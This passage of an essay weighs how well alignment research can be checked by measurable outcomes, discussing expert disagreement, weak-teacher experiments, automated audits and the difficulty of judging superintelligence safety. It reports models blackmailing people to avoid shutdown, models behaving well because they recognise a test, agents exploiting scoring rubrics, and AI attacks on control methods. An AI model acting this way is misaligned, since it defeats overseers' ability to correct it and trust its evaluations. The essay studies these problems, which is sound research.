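Experts also disagree about software more than the intuition suggests. Maintainers rejected many human patches that their own projects had already merged, and Wang and colleagues couldn't classify most of the suspicious patches they inspected. In alignment, Bean and colleagues found that benchmark definitions were often contested. We can't tell from these results which field has more agreement, because the alignment result is about definitions, while the software results are about individual patches that the researchers didn't select to be representative.

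A fairer comparison would have several experts independently judge the same patches for bugs and several others independently judge the same conversations for honesty. Even then, the result could depend on the choice of statistic. Suppose two experts agree on 92% of the conversations and each calls 5% of them dishonest, while two programmers agree on 80% of the patches and each accepts half. Raw agreement is higher on the conversations, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement there and 50% on the patches. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore about 0.16 for the conversations and 0.60 for the patches.

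Agreement between judges would depend as much on how a property is defined as on which field it comes from. Experts would probably agree more often on whether a model stated a falsehood than on whether it should have volunteered an unwelcome fact. Programmers would likewise agree more often on whether a program still crashes than on whether a repair is complete. In both fields, researchers can get more agreement by defining the property narrowly, but then the check covers less of what people mean by "honest" or "fixed".

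Experts can also agree and be wrong, as physicists once were about the aether. The claim that experts agree more about capabilities than about alignment is most convincing for what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, where he sees widespread and persistent disagreement that no experiment can resolve. For ordinary bugs and lies, the claim is a plausible guess.

### How much of alignment research can use outcome checks

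Leike thinks researchers can already measure progress in many areas of alignment. His examples include the share of the performance gap recovered in work with weak teachers, automated audits like those in Petri, and attacks by AI systems on methods for controlling an untrustworthy model. Elsewhere, he suggests writing a careful rubric, letting AI agents try to score well on it, and fixing it when they exploit it.

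Leike also reports some success with this approach. Anthropic made training examples and prompts to deal with "agentic misalignment", which includes cases where a model blackmails people to avoid being shut down. He wrote that the measured rate fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there since. In the August 2026 study, AI agents found effective fixes for several other failures in small models.

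A model might produce such results only because it recognises the test and behaves well in response. While training Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made the model much more likely to notice it was being tested. The final model noticed tests less often and also misbehaved less. If it had been behaving well mainly because it knew it was being tested, making it less aware of tests should have made the results worse. This is reassuring, though it is a company's brief account of one of its own models, and Leike himself calls automated auditing a very imperfect measure.

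Being able to calculate a score doesn't make it relevant. A reader of Leike's essay objected that the recovered performance gap doesn't reflect the hard problem researchers are trying to study. In those experiments, the researchers know the right answers and hide them from the weak teacher, but if a future system outperformed every human expert, nobody would know the right answers.

Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that come somewhat closer to that situation. Researchers could choose tasks that specialists can judge but other people can't, then test whether a supervision method helps non-specialists reach the specialists' verdict. They could also give an AI agent the notes from a research project that finished after the agent's training data ended, and compare its conclusions with the known result. Both experiments give researchers an answer to check against, which they usually lack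 for such judgments. They would still have to argue that a method that works on these tasks will work where no specialist knows the answer.

Carlsmith hopes to make progress in stages. If AI systems can safely do the empirical part of alignment research, people could use them to run enormous numbers of experiments on supervision, how training generalises and detecting deception. Better methods from those experiments might then help people evaluate conceptual work. Anthropic seems to have had a similar idea when it chose its first project for automated alignment researchers. In an April 2026 post, Leike wrote that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. He said his team chose the weak-teacher problem because progress on it might let AI agents work on fuzzier problems.

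### The part that outcome checks don't reach

Leike is optimistic, but he thinks the hardest problem is unsolved. People can read and understand what current models produce. Once they can't, he expects alignment work to resemble raising a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which researchers have reliable answers don't benefit from extra reasoning, so his team's techniques don't help with them.

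Other researchers expect current successes to carry over poorly. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that much will start to break down once models are far beyond human ability. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, focuses on inner alignment, which is roughly whether training gives a model the goals its developers intended. It argues that researchers have encountered this problem, but not yet the main reasons to expect it to be hard. One reason is that rewarding a model for results on long real-world tasks may select for misaligned agents. If this is right, even excellent scores on tests for today's failures are weak evidence about the failures that matter most.

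Somebody also has to combine the results of many studies into a judgment about whether a model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't secretly pursuing its own aims, and each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 20% chance of being false, then there is a 20% chance that all ten mislead, even if every experiment is crisp. Estimating where the real chance lies between one in ten million and one in five is a fuzzy task.

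Leike replies that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They only need to build a system as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to continue the work. Since alignment research is their own field, they should be able to understand what such a system does. He adds that decisions requiring taste take up only a small fraction of his team's research time. That is probably true, but the time a decision takes doesn't show how much it matters. A team might take an afternoon to choose which failure to study and then run experiments for six months, and those experiments would not reveal a danger that the choice had excluded.

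Carlsmith has met people who think conceptual work is almost the only alignment research that matters, and others who consider it nearly irrelevant. His own position is in between. He expects the path to safe superintelligence to require some ideas that experiments and formal methods can't immediately test, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy automated researcher without major advances of that kind. No outcome check can currently settle this disagreement, even though the value of all the outcome-checked work depends on the answer.

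### Which comparisons the objection weakens

The difference-in-degree argument is strongest against the habit of trusting a capabilities score more than an alignment score just because of its field. If a company reports a six-point gain in coding and a six-point gain in honesty, readers should ask the same questions about both. Sometimes the alignment result will be more reliable. For example, Wan and colleagues found a gap between two jailbreak methods that persisted with every grader they tried.

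The objection is much weaker when someone compares a measured gain in coding with an untested argument that a future system will be safe. Both involve some judgment, but people can rerun the coding test, vary its conditions and see how programmers fare with the model. Much of the safety argument may depend on assumptions that nobody can test yet. This difference in degree is large enough to justify treating the two claims very differently.

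The objection also doesn't remove the difference in how much harm a mistake can do. A company that trusts a bad coding benchmark may release a disappointing product and then try again, but one that wrongly concludes that a very powerful model is safe may not get a second attempt. Finding more human judgment in capabilities research doesn't reduce that danger, and may be a reason to take it more seriously, because careful human screening still left many flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified. A safety benchmark could contain just as many, and there may be no harmless way to discover the most dangerous failures through use.
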